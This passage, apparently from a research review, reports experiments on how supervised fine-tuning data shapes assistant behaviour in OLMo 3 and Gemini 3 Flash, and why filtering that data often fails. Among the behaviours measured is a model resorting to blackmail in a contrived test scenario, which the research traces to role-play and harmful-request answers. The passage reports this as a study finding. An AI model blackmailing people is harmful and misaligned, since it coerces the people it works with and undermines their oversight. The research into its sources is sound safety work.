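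However, elicitation does not explain everything. If fine-tuning taught the model to validate feelings, removing the right documents should have helped, as it did for refusal. Diffuse teaching is a better explanation here, and it also fits an experiment in which Rosser and Lee removed more and more documents that the judge had linked to both-sides framing. The behaviour declined, but no faster than when they removed random documents. But an elicited behaviour could decline the same way if a model with less fine-tuning acts as the assistant less consistently.

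To reduce the role of earlier training, they repeated some tests on OLMo 3 before mid-training. After four times as much fine-tuning, this model also became a coherent assistant with mostly the same behaviours. Filtering worked somewhat better, especially for the validation of feelings at 10%, and training on a narrow set of documents reproduced less of the assistant's behaviour. Both changes would be expected if fine-tuning elicits what a model has already learned, since this model had less to elicit. But filtering still had only a weak effect, and the test cannot show whether pretraining had already supplied the behaviours, because the model gave usable answers only 0.6% of the time before fine-tuning, too few to measure its habits.

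Rosser and Lee say that confirming their explanation would take further work. They used a small sample of the fine-tuning data and trained only a limited set of added parameters, because retraining was the most expensive part of the project. A model might learn more from the full data than it did from the sample.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) tests the training data by changing the answers in it instead of removing documents. Fine-tuning is a natural place to look for the source of a behaviour in Google's models, because in Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), versions of Gemini with only pretraining and fine-tuning behaved much like the finished models on a range of safety tests.

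The team fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data and varied which model had written the answers. They measured three behaviours: doubting that the year is 2026, resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario, and expressing negative emotion when told repeatedly that an answer is wrong. Training on OLMo's prompts reduced negative emotion by a similar amount whichever model had written the answers. The blackmail and the doubts about the date persisted when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from OLMo's original data. Pretraining alone had therefore not made these two behaviours permanent, since changing only the answers removed them.

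They then changed the answers for small groups of prompts. For doubts about the date, the group was the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail it was the 540 where an answer involved role play. The results were broadly the same for both:

| Chosen prompts | All other prompts | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | OLMo's answers | present |
| OLMo's answers | Gemini's answers | absent |
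| Removed | Gemini's answers | present |

Gemini's answers to the chosen prompts can therefore produce the behaviour, but removing them has almost no effect because the remaining answers are enough to produce it. Replacing them with OLMo's answers reduces the behaviour because OLMo's answers teach the model to respond differently in exactly the situations where it would appear. The group therefore counts as a source of the behaviour when tested by replacing the answers, but not by removing them.

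When Google DeepMind replaced random answers instead, doubts about the date increased smoothly with the share of Gemini's answers, as we would expect if the teaching were spread across many examples. The results for blackmail were noisier, but it increased with fewer of Gemini's answers. Using them for 89 prompts about harmful requests, less than 1% of the data, was enough.

These results also suggest that the two explanations can overlap. A model may learn many possible characters in pretraining, then infer which one to play from evidence spread across thousands of fine-tuning answers. Google DeepMind considers this possibility alongside a simpler one, in which filters miss mild versions of a behaviour and the model generalises from those. Its experiments, which it calls preliminary, don't settle which is right.
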